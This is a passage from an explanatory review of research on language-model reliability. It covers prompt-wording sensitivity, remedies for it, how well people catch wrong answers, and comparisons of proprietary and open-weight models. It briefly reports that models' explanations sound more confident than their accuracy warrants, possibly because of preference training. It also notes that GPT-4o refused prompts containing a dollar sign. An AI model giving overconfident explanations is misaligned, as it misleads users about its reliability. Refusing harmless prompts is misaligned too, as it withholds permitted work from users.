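Their method hides some of the words and records how the score of the right answer changes. If *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer, the score is *v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The interaction between two words is the part of the score that appears only when both are visible. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, it is

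*I*(green, hand) = *v*(green, hand) − *v*(green) − *v*(hand) + *v*(neither).

If the four scores are 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction is 1.7, so most of the effect comes from the combination. The same rule extends to larger sets of words, and the interactions always add up to the model's full score. Most interactions are close to zero. In the examples that Qin and colleagues checked, the largest 3 to 5% were enough to reproduce the scores with little error.

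One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt switched a model's choice from B, dogs, to A, chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination no longer supported the right answer.

To score a model, Qin and colleagues compare each important interaction under two formats:

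|*I* − *I*′| / ((|*I*| + |*I*′|) / 2).

A value of 0 means no change, and 2 means the interaction disappeared or reversed its sign. Averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is a large change, equivalent to every interaction keeping its sign and changing by a factor of about 4.5.

Comparisons within model families point to four things that reduce this score:

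- Almost all models trained to follow instructions scored lower than their base models.
- Within a series, larger models scored lower than smaller ones.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The difference remained when Qin and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of active parameters. They suggest that a small change in the prompt may send the text through different parts.
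- Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the score, and for most models the first example had the largest effect.

All four mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and improved little. The pattern also held for open-ended questions, and when prompts were paraphrased or their instructions reordered as well as when their formatting changed.

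Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with model size, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 0.156 for the 70-billion version. This seems to contradict the finding on size, but the two studies measure different things. A model that fails under every wording has a standard deviation of zero, so the standard deviation can rise when a model becomes able to succeed under some wordings. The interaction score doesn't depend on success in this way.

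This measure has a different weakness as a guide for users, because most of the important interactions changed even when the answer stayed the same, which a user would never notice. Across the 50 models, those with higher scores changed their answers more often, so the measure has some bearing on behavior, but it can't be used to predict how many answers a particular change of wording will affect.

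### Why similar prompts can produce different answers

Liu and Chu approach the problem with calculus. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises the list layer by layer until it predicts the next token. Call the hidden states of two equivalent prompts *h*₀ and *h*₁, and let *g* be the gradient, which describes how strongly the log probability of the right answer responds to small changes in *h*₀. A first-order approximation, which treats the model as a straight line near *h*₀, gives

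Δ log *p* ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀),

and from this follows a limit on the size of the change:

|Δ log *p*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

The answer can't change much if the model represents the two prompts similarly, or if the answer responds weakly to changes in that representation. With a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 20, the log probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most about 2.7. It might not change at all if the prompts differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

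Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved images of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. They conclude that language models fail to group prompts with the same meaning.

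That contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, they first scaled all the lists to the same length, so that no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language models. If the hidden states simply get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will grow even if their directions stay equally similar. A high limit also means only that the answer could change a lot, not that it does, and the straight-line approximation is least reliable when the distance is large.

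Liu and Chu provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they copied the hidden state for one wording into the model while it was processing another, then let it continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between wordings was 2.49, or a twelvefold difference in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, or about twofold. This supports the claim that distance inside the model drives the difference in output, but some of the reduction is built into the method because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two computations can diverge.

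Typing errors usually moved the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then synonym replacements for one to three words. Typing errors break familiar words into unusual tokens, which probably explains the order.

Liu and Chu found that the template, the fixed text around a question, accounted for more of the variation in the right answer's score than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. Differences among the twelve templates help explain this. Some end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a much less natural continuation. Stopping there would lower the scores of A, B, C and D together, whatever the question. If all four fall by the same amount, the model's choice among them stays the same. The result therefore shows that templates strongly affect how readily a model produces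 a letter, but it is weaker evidence that they affect whether the model picks the right one.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

The main objection to this research, made by Hua and colleagues in 2025, is that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid answer matching. If the right answer is B and a scoring program looks for that letter, it will mark the reply "Dogs are the only ones that don't" wrong even though the reply is correct. Switching from a prompt that produces letters to one that produces sentences will therefore lower measured accuracy even if the model answers just as many questions correctly. Rigid matching could also explain part of Phi-4-mini's improvement at reading code when the prompt included a worked example.

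Measuring probabilities avoids text matching, but an answer's format can still affect the score. When Liu and Chu measure the probability of a particular letter, a model that is about to write a sentence will score badly because of its format. Qin and colleagues' score has the same weakness on multiple-choice tests. Leidinger and colleagues used a safer method: they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", and took the higher one, even if the model was more likely to write something else. OPT 30B's 16-point difference between "may" and "might" therefore can't come from a program that failed to recognize an answer. One of the wordings may have pushed the model toward "yes" for all reviews, but that would still be a real effect of wording on its judgment.

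The instruction-following results are stronger evidence because they concern newer models and the scoring needs no answer key. A program can count the words in a reply regardless of how it is phrased. Faulty variants, rather than sensitivity to wording, could have lowered the scores, since one language model wrote the variants and another checked them. But the checker caught 898 of 900 test cases with deliberate errors, and GPT-5 succeeded on all ten versions of 78% of the requests, so most of the variants must be feasible. For a strong recent model, a 5.5-point loss from three rephrasings is a more believable estimate than the gaps of 45 or 76 points from 2024.

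In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples, so different examples favored different phrasings. If a phrasing simply brought out replies in the wrong format, it should lower results on most examples together. Matching errors could still vary from example to example, so this result doesn't rule them out, but it makes them a less natural explanation.

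So rigid matching probably inflated many of the published figures, by amounts that vary from test to test. It can't explain failures that a word counter detects.

### Questions that also divide people

Some instability may come from the questions. Barrie and colleagues explain that a model's label is most likely to flip when two labels are almost equally plausible. For example, if a model gives a tweet a 52% chance of being populist, a new wording that lowers the log odds by 0.2 would reduce that chance to 47% and change the label. The same shift would reduce the chance for a clearly populist tweet only from 95% to 94%.

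When rewording a prompt changes a model's label for a borderline tweet, it is hard to call the change an error if people also disagree about the label. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 100 texts from each. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the researchers. Clarifying a vague set of coding rules increased agreement among the researchers, and between the researchers and the models.

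Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement between models, not how one model's answers vary with wording. Together with Barrie and colleagues' explanation, Nakamura's result makes it likely that sensitivity to wording is also concentrated on ambiguous texts, but doesn't demonstrate it. Leidinger and colleagues found that ambiguous words didn't predict performance, but this isn't a counterexample because they studied ambiguity in the instructions, not in the texts to be judged.

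Ambiguity doesn't explain the failures on clear tasks. The question of whether dogs lay eggs has a clear answer, and a limit of 610 words is no vaguer than a limit of 600. The right response to instability therefore depends on the task. A change in the answer to a sum shows a fault in the model, but when a model's labels for tweets change with the wording, a researcher should first check whether the definition of "populist" is clear, and can use the disagreements to choose which tweets a person should read.

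### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is to average over several wordings. In a benchmark, this makes the score less dependent on one lucky or unlucky prompt, although the model remains as sensitive as before. For a single question, a user can ask in several ways and take the most common answer. If five wordings are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 99% of the time. If each wording instead has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Voting can therefore make a persistent error look more certain. It also requires a separate query for each wording.

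When a program can check the replies, using it works better than taking a vote. Dong and colleagues let models try each version of a request several times and counted the version as successful if at least one reply passed. With three attempts per version, the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded on all ten versions more often than Llama 3.3 70B did with one attempt (71%). Gains leveled off at about 12 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time, and all ten versions will succeed 99% of the time. But this approach works only for requirements that software can verify, such as length or format, and not for judging whether a blog post gives good advice.

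Simpler changes to the prompt have mixed effects. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, worked examples made the models' internal interactions more stable, although the order of the examples can itself cause variation. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a general instruction to follow instructions carefully didn't help, and some prompts that gave the model a personality lowered the score on all ten versions by up to 8.2%. More reasoning usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse. Searching for a better prompt can raise accuracy on a task, but each new task needs its own search, and Sadrieh found that one phrasing is rarely the best for every example.

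Training is a more lasting solution. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the IFEval requests, its score on all ten versions rose from about 35% to more than 45%. Training on a general set of instructions lowered the score slightly. The variants that helped came from the same original requests as the test, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of request.

Sadrieh looked at why training on many phrasings doesn't work better. Each phrasing of an example produces its own gradient, a set of changes to the model's parameters, and standard training averages these gradients. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings gave changes in opposite directions, and averaging canceled about a fifth of the total size of the changes. His methods, adapted from techniques for merging separately trained models, first discard some of the changes. For each parameter,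 they then average only the changes in the dominant direction. If three phrasings give changes of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4, the ordinary average is 0.23, while the merged change is 0.55.

This nearly halved the variance across phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy, when Sadrieh updated all of a model's parameters. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29%, so a good deal of sensitivity remains. Simply training on more phrasings gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make results on individual examples more stable. Neither did two methods that explicitly reward a model for treating different phrasings alike, because their gains on the training tasks didn't transfer to the test tasks.

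## Can users tell when a model is wrong?

None of these remedies removes every wrong answer, and the usual safeguard against the rest is for a person to read the output and correct it before it does harm. This works only if people can tell which answers are wrong, and experiments suggest they often can't unless the answer is easy to check.

### Checking answers in the 2024 study

Zhou and colleagues ran two surveys alongside their tests of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM. They recruited participants, mostly non-experts, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. In one survey, people judged how hard questions were and tried to solve some, so the researchers could compare expected difficulty with people's actual performance and their confidence in themselves.

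In the other survey, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. Its probability is

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) · P(accepted | wrong).

A range of difficulty is safe for users if this product is close to zero, either because the model rarely makes mistakes or because people notice them. The researchers found safe ranges only for easy additions and for a wider span of anagrams.

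Answers to anagrams and short sums are easy to check. If a model wrongly unscrambles "myyum" as "mummy", anyone can count the letters and see that the answer has three *m*s instead of two, even if they couldn't have found "yummy" themselves. A short sum takes a few seconds to redo. But checking a model's answer about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto takes about as much knowledge as answering the question. When a model lists a patient's prescriptions, every drug listed may be correct but another may be missing, and the user can find the omission only by rereading the medical history. The GPT models made notable errors even on easy anagrams, so the safe range for anagrams probably exists more because people catch errors than because the models avoid them.

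Models made more errors as questions got harder, but participants didn't reject more answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that users can recognize a hard question and still trust the answer too much. Perhaps participants had no grounds for rejecting a particular answer, since a hard question only makes an error more likely. But they could have chosen "unsure" in such cases.

According to Engadget, the volunteers typically judged between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers to be right. If so, they rejected or doubted most of the wrong answers, and José Hernández-Orallo's conclusion in the same article, "Humans are not able to supervise these models", goes too far. However, the paper describes the measure as a share of all attempted answers, not just the wrong ones, which would mean the volunteers missed a much larger share of the errors. For example, if half of the attempts were wrong, and 20%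 of all attempts were wrong answers that people accepted, then people missed 40% of the errors.

In a statement from UPV, the team's university in Valencia, co-author Wout Schellaert argues that user supervision is not the solution. The paper proposes collecting many more human judgments of this kind and using them in training, so that models produce fewer wrong answers that people accept.

### Expecting too much after one good answer

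A model's earlier answers also influence which questions users choose to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one answer to another. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in the benchmarks MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which includes many reasoning puzzles.

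For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their minds with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor based only on whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore seem to generalize in fairly consistent ways. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones, with BERT predicting an average 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

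These habits mislead people when a model's abilities don't follow the human pattern. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2-70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. The same model kept track of three soccer players who swapped positions but failed on an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't pick out the clearly immoral act when the choices were stabbing someone and taking away a child's games.

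A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic and always gets a right answer. If the same user trusts the stronger model with all mathematics, and a third of the questions involve single-variable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong. The share of right answers is

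Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is how often the user gives question *x* to model *f*, and *t*(*x*, *f*) is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. The frequencies *h* are an operational profile, but one that depends on what the user believes about the model.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on pairs of questions:

score = *y* · *b* + α · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*).

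Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, *b* is a person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with that weighting should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), the threshold in the table. The researchers divided each average score by its highest possible value. They took the beliefs from BERT's predictions rather than directly from respondents.

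| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2 70B | Llama-2 7B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and 90% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

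However, the differences at the strict end are tiny. At 99%, the score is roughly one minus the average belief on questions the model gets wrong. BERT's predictions therefore imply that a person would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions they failed, with a difference of only a point or two between the models. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs, so this difference may be due to chance.

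At a strict threshold, the score also barely depends on how often a model fails. Suppose one model fails on 20 questions in 100 and another fails on 60, and people wrongly trust each model on 60% of its failures. The two would score about the same, but users would accept 12 wrong answers from the first and 36 from the second. The study is good evidence that one right answer can mislead people about the next question, but much weaker evidence that people would be better off with Alpaca than with GPT-4 when the stakes are high.

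### What people infer from an explanation

Most answers come with an explanation, which might help a reader judge them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

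The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and didn't show to participants. Each cell of the table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better), followed by the AUROC (higher is better).

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
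| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

People given the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities distinguished them much better, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

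People also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may account for part of this. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly, which lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy to 63%, from 85% on a larger trivia sample. A participant with a realistic idea of the model's usual accuracy on trivia would have looked overconfident here. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

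Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the explanations sound more confident than the models are. Training on human preferences may favor long, detailed explanations because people like them. And once a model has given an answer, it may produce text that makes that answer seem likely. The experiment also left the models little room to express doubt, because the researchers gave each model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer.

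In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them find errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with no clear difference between the two.

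People's estimates were more accurate for all three models when "not sure" was paired with low model confidence and "sure" with high confidence, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cutoffs between the three wordings that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649, which is still better than with ordinary explanations, but by a smaller margin than with the best cutoffs.

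Asking a model to express doubt can change its answer as well as its tone. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it ended by endorsing a different, wrong option.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence showed participants which answers were doubtful, but it didn't help them answer the exam questions more accurately, because they rarely knew a better answer. They chose their own answers after reading the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a colleague.

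### Confident wording and newer models

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how much people rely on confident phrasing, including in tests of GPT-4o (2024). For each language, 45 bilingual participants saw 30 trivia questions with replies in English and 30 with replies in the other language. The researchers chose difficult questions so that participants would have to depend on the reply instead of their own knowledge. For comparison, they included replies with no expression of confidence.

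They then estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying two rates:

risk = P(a person relies on a confident phrase) · (the model's rate of overconfidence).

For example, if people relied on confident phrases 60% of the time and the rate of overconfidence was 15%, the risk would be 9%. The study's estimates for GPT-4o include values from 7.5 to 11.7%. These estimates combine people's behavior on trivia with the model's overconfidence on MMLU, so they are projections, not counts of errors that people accepted. People who knew something about the subject might rely less on a confident phrase when the answer was wrong.

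None of these experiments used a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and newer models make fewer errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that obvious fabrications are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries go unnoticed, and that people might stop checking if models become accurate enough. This is a journalist's argument, not an experimental result, but if it is right, more errors could go unnoticed even as models improve. For example, if a model is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches 70% of the errors, six wrong answers in 100 go unnoticed. If a better model is wrong 10% of the time but the user catches only 30% of the errors, seven go unnoticed.

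### Experts, practice and real work

Experts should be better at spotting errors in their own field, but there is little evidence on how much better. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each exam topic without help, and compared those who expected to get more than half of the questions right with the rest. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the other, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect, and the calibration errors were nearly equal. The results for PaLM 2 were similar. But people who think they know a subject aren't necessarily experts in it, so this doesn't show how well a doctor would spot errors in medical answers.

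Expertise probably helps more when checking an answer takes knowledge, as with the science questions, than when it takes patience. For example, a doctor checking whether a list of prescriptions is complete still has to read the whole medical history.

Users may also improve with practice. Respondents in the generalization study saw only one answer before revising each estimate, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. Vafa and colleagues expect that people's generalizations may change as they understand the models better. However, users learn from errors only if they discover them. Someone who accepts a wrong answer about a city near Toronto may never find out, and will count it as a success.

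The tasks were also short, and participants had little or nothing to lose from a mistake. In real work, people may check more carefully because they will bear the consequences, and they can consult other sources or rephrase the question. They may also have to check a long report instead of a single answer. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions.

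## Do proprietary and open-weight models fail in the same way?

People who can't tell when a model is wrong can still choose a more reliable model. Whether a model is proprietary or open-weight matters to that choice only if reliability differs between the two groups. People can also ask a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

### Confounds in comparing the two groups

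Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so if proprietary and open-weight models fail differently, the cause must be another difference between the groups, such as size, training or the service that runs the model. Size is hard to rule out because developers of proprietary models often don't disclose it. Test contamination is a problem in both groups. A model trained on the test questions will score higher without being more reliable, and outsiders usually can't check for this because many developers of open-weight models also withhold their training data.

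A proprietary service may include parts that a tester can't see. A hidden system prompt could make a model more cautious, as a visible one did in the AbstentionBench experiments. A fallback model may answer some questions, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for Claude Fable 5. Default reasoning effort also varies, so a test that runs one model at high effort and another at low effort partly measures the difference in effort.

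Developers can update a proprietary model without notice, so old scores may not be reproducible. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models' behavior drifts in long coding sessions, therefore lists the exact model identifier and the dates of data collection. Open weights make this problem easier to fix. One company retired its DeepSeek-V3 service before the researchers repeated a test, so they ran the same version through another provider.

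Several companies may host the same open-weight model, but their services aren't identical. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences in safety filters, in how much text the model can take in and in quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits to save memory and can change the answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 services offering 14 open-weight models. Some declared 16 bits per parameter, some declared 4, and some gave no figure. Prices for the same model varied up to thirtyfold. The researchers asked each service the same 96 questions four times, with automatic switching between providers turned off, and compared its answers with those from other hosts of the same model. Without such a comparison, a poor result may be due to the host rather than the model.

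### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of proprietary and open-weight models should use models of similar ability, because a weaker model has more opportunities to give a wrong answer. Suppose two models each decline one in ten of the questions they can't answer. If one can't answer 25 questions in 100, it will give 22.5 wrong answers on average, while one that can't answer 40 will give 36.

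*IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test on Islamic law, found that four proprietary models hallucinated in 22% of cases on average, and five open-weight models in 36%. But the proprietary models also answered correctly about 20 percentage points more often, and the open-weight group included the small Llama 3.1 8B. The groups declined to answer at nearly the same rate, 3.4% and 4.4%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compared more evenly matched groups, which were about equally good at tasks they should carry out. Its proprietary models abstained more accurately by 9.4 points.

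Researchers should give every model the same prompts and score the replies the same way. They should repeat runs to estimate how much of a difference could be chance, and test several models from each developer to separate the effect of openness from one company's practices. *RoParQ* (2025), a study of paraphrased questions, includes a small and a medium-sized model from each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, but only one model each from Google and Anthropic.

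*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) comes close to meeting these requirements. Ten models, five from each group, answered the same requests for scholarly references in four fields, with three repetitions. A program looked up all 69,557 citations in three databases and counted as fabricated any it couldn't confirm. A second model searched the web for 75 of the rejected citations and found that eight were real, so the fabrication rates below are somewhat too high.

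| Developer | Group | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proprietary | GPT-4o mini 45%, GPT-5-nano 23%, GPT-5-mini 11% |
| Anthropic | Proprietary | Claude Haiku 3.5 49%, Claude Haiku 4.5 57% |
| Meta | Open-weight | Llama 4 Scout 49%, Llama 4 Maverick 34% |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | DeepSeek-V3.1 29% |
| Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Kimi K2.5 47% |
| Mistral | Open-weight | Mistral Small 3 48% |

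The best and worst models are both proprietary. Pooling all the citations gives a fabrication rate of 42.3% for the proprietary models and 41.3% for the open-weight ones. Averaging the models' individual rates reverses the order, giving 37.1% and 41.5%. The results differ because the GPT-5 models gave only about half as many citations as most of the others, so they count for less in the pool. Giving fewer citations may also have helped them avoid fabrication.

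In the audit, OpenAI's newer small models fabricated far fewer citations than its older one, while Anthropic's newer model fabricated more than its predecessor. A user would learn more from a model's name and version than from whether its weights are public. But the audit didn't include the most capable proprietary models.

### Sensitivity to prompts in models that read images

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), by contrast, concluded in *Promptception* that proprietary models are more sensitive to prompts. They tested two proprietary models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and eight open-weight models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, all of which accept both text and images. They kept the multiple-choice questions and images the same and wrote 61 kinds of prompt. Some had bad grammar or unusual formatting, some included a threat to penalize errors, and others included instructions to reason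 step by step or play a role.

Most open-weight models with 7 to 38 billion parameters were less sensitive to the prompt than the two proprietary models. The exception was Molmo-7B, which was very sensitive, as was the one-billion-parameter model.

Many of these prompts aren't paraphrases, though. One tells the model to act as a careless student who often makes mistakes. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, this prompt reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 51.5% to 20.1%, while the open-weight InternVL2.5-38B fell only from 68.5% to 64.9%. Gemini did what the prompt asked, so it's odd to count the drop as a failure. Other prompts allow the model to reason before it answers, so they change the amount of computation as well as the wording.

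The next table shows how much these prompts matter. For seven of the models, it gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst prompt on MMStar, calculated from the published accuracies. The last column also excludes five prompts that ask for reasoning or leave room for it.

| Model | Group | All prompts | Without the careless student | Also without reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
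| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 36.5 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 43.0 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | Open-weight | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Open-weight | 12.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open-weight | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Molmo-7B | Open-weight | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | Open-weight | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |

Without these prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro varies about as much as InternVL2.5-38B. GPT-4o still varies more than the mid-sized open-weight models, but less than Molmo-7B or the smallest InternVL model.

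The same reasoning prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points but lowered the accuracy of some open-weight models. The smallest InternVL model sometimes copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of choosing an answer letter. A large difference in accuracy between prompts can therefore mean either that a model follows instructions closely or that it fails to follow them.

The comparison also wasn't quite equal. GPT-4o often refused to answer when a prompt contained a dollar sign, so the researchers removed the sign from its prompts. They left its refusals out of the accuracy calculation but counted unusable replies from the other models as errors.

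Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to more thorough instruction training in proprietary models. This is plausible, but they had no matched models to test it on. It can also be reconciled with Zhou and colleagues' finding that post-trained GPT models were less sensitive to wording than base models, because training could make a model less sensitive to rewording that keeps the meaning and more responsive to instructions that change the task.

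On text, open-weight models are sensitive to wording too. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by 6 to 10 points.

### Repeating a clinical note

A model's output can also vary when the prompt stays exactly the same. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had 12 models write clinical notes from 112 role-played doctor-patient conversations. Each model wrote every note ten times, at settings meant to remove randomness.

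The researchers counted how many of the 45 possible pairs among the ten notes were identical word for word. If nine notes were identical and one differed, 36 pairs would match, a rate of 80%. The researchers also compared the notes with one another and with an expert's note using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning from numerical representations of the text. The table gives the median results for nine of the models.

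| Model | Group | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to expert note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Proprietary | 100% | 100 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 0% | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Open-weight | 100% | 100 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 80% | 100 | 85.9 |
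| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 22% | 96.3 | 86.7 |
| Mistral Small | Open-weight | 62% | 100 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Large | Open-weight | 9% | 97.8 | 84.4 |

Carandang and colleagues found that Meta's models were generally the most consistent and OpenAI's the least. Smaller models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral were more consistent than larger ones from the same developer. The larger models' notes were usually closer to the expert's at Anthropic and Meta, but a smaller model came closest at Mistral and OpenAI.

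Llama 3.2 1B wrote the same note every time, but that note was less similar to the expert's than those of any other model, while GPT-4o mini's notes were the most similar even though it never repeated one exactly. Consistency depends only on whether a model makes the same choices each time, so a model that always leaves out a patient's allergy is perfectly consistent. Exact repetition is also a strict test for long text, since "reports pain" and "complains of pain" count as different even though they mean the same thing.

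The ranking of developers is uncertain. The researchers ran OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service and all the others through Amazon's, so the service may account for some of OpenAI's variation. Models from the same developer also differed widely, with Claude 3.5 Haiku repeating every note exactly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically repeating none. When consistency is measured by meaning instead of wording, GPT-4o scores slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B.

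Carandang and colleagues rated Llama 3.1 70B the most reliable model overall and recommended running it or Mistral Small locally, which keeps patient data private. But the better models have similar similarity scores, and a single wrong dose may barely change a BERTScore. A hospital would have to check the facts in the notes before relying on this ranking.

### Do different families make the same mistakes?

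Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results for 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, which includes many proprietary models, and 349 open-weight models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

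The researchers then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the open-weight models, sharing a developer added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Models with a common origin therefore agree more, but strong models share errors even when they come from different companies.

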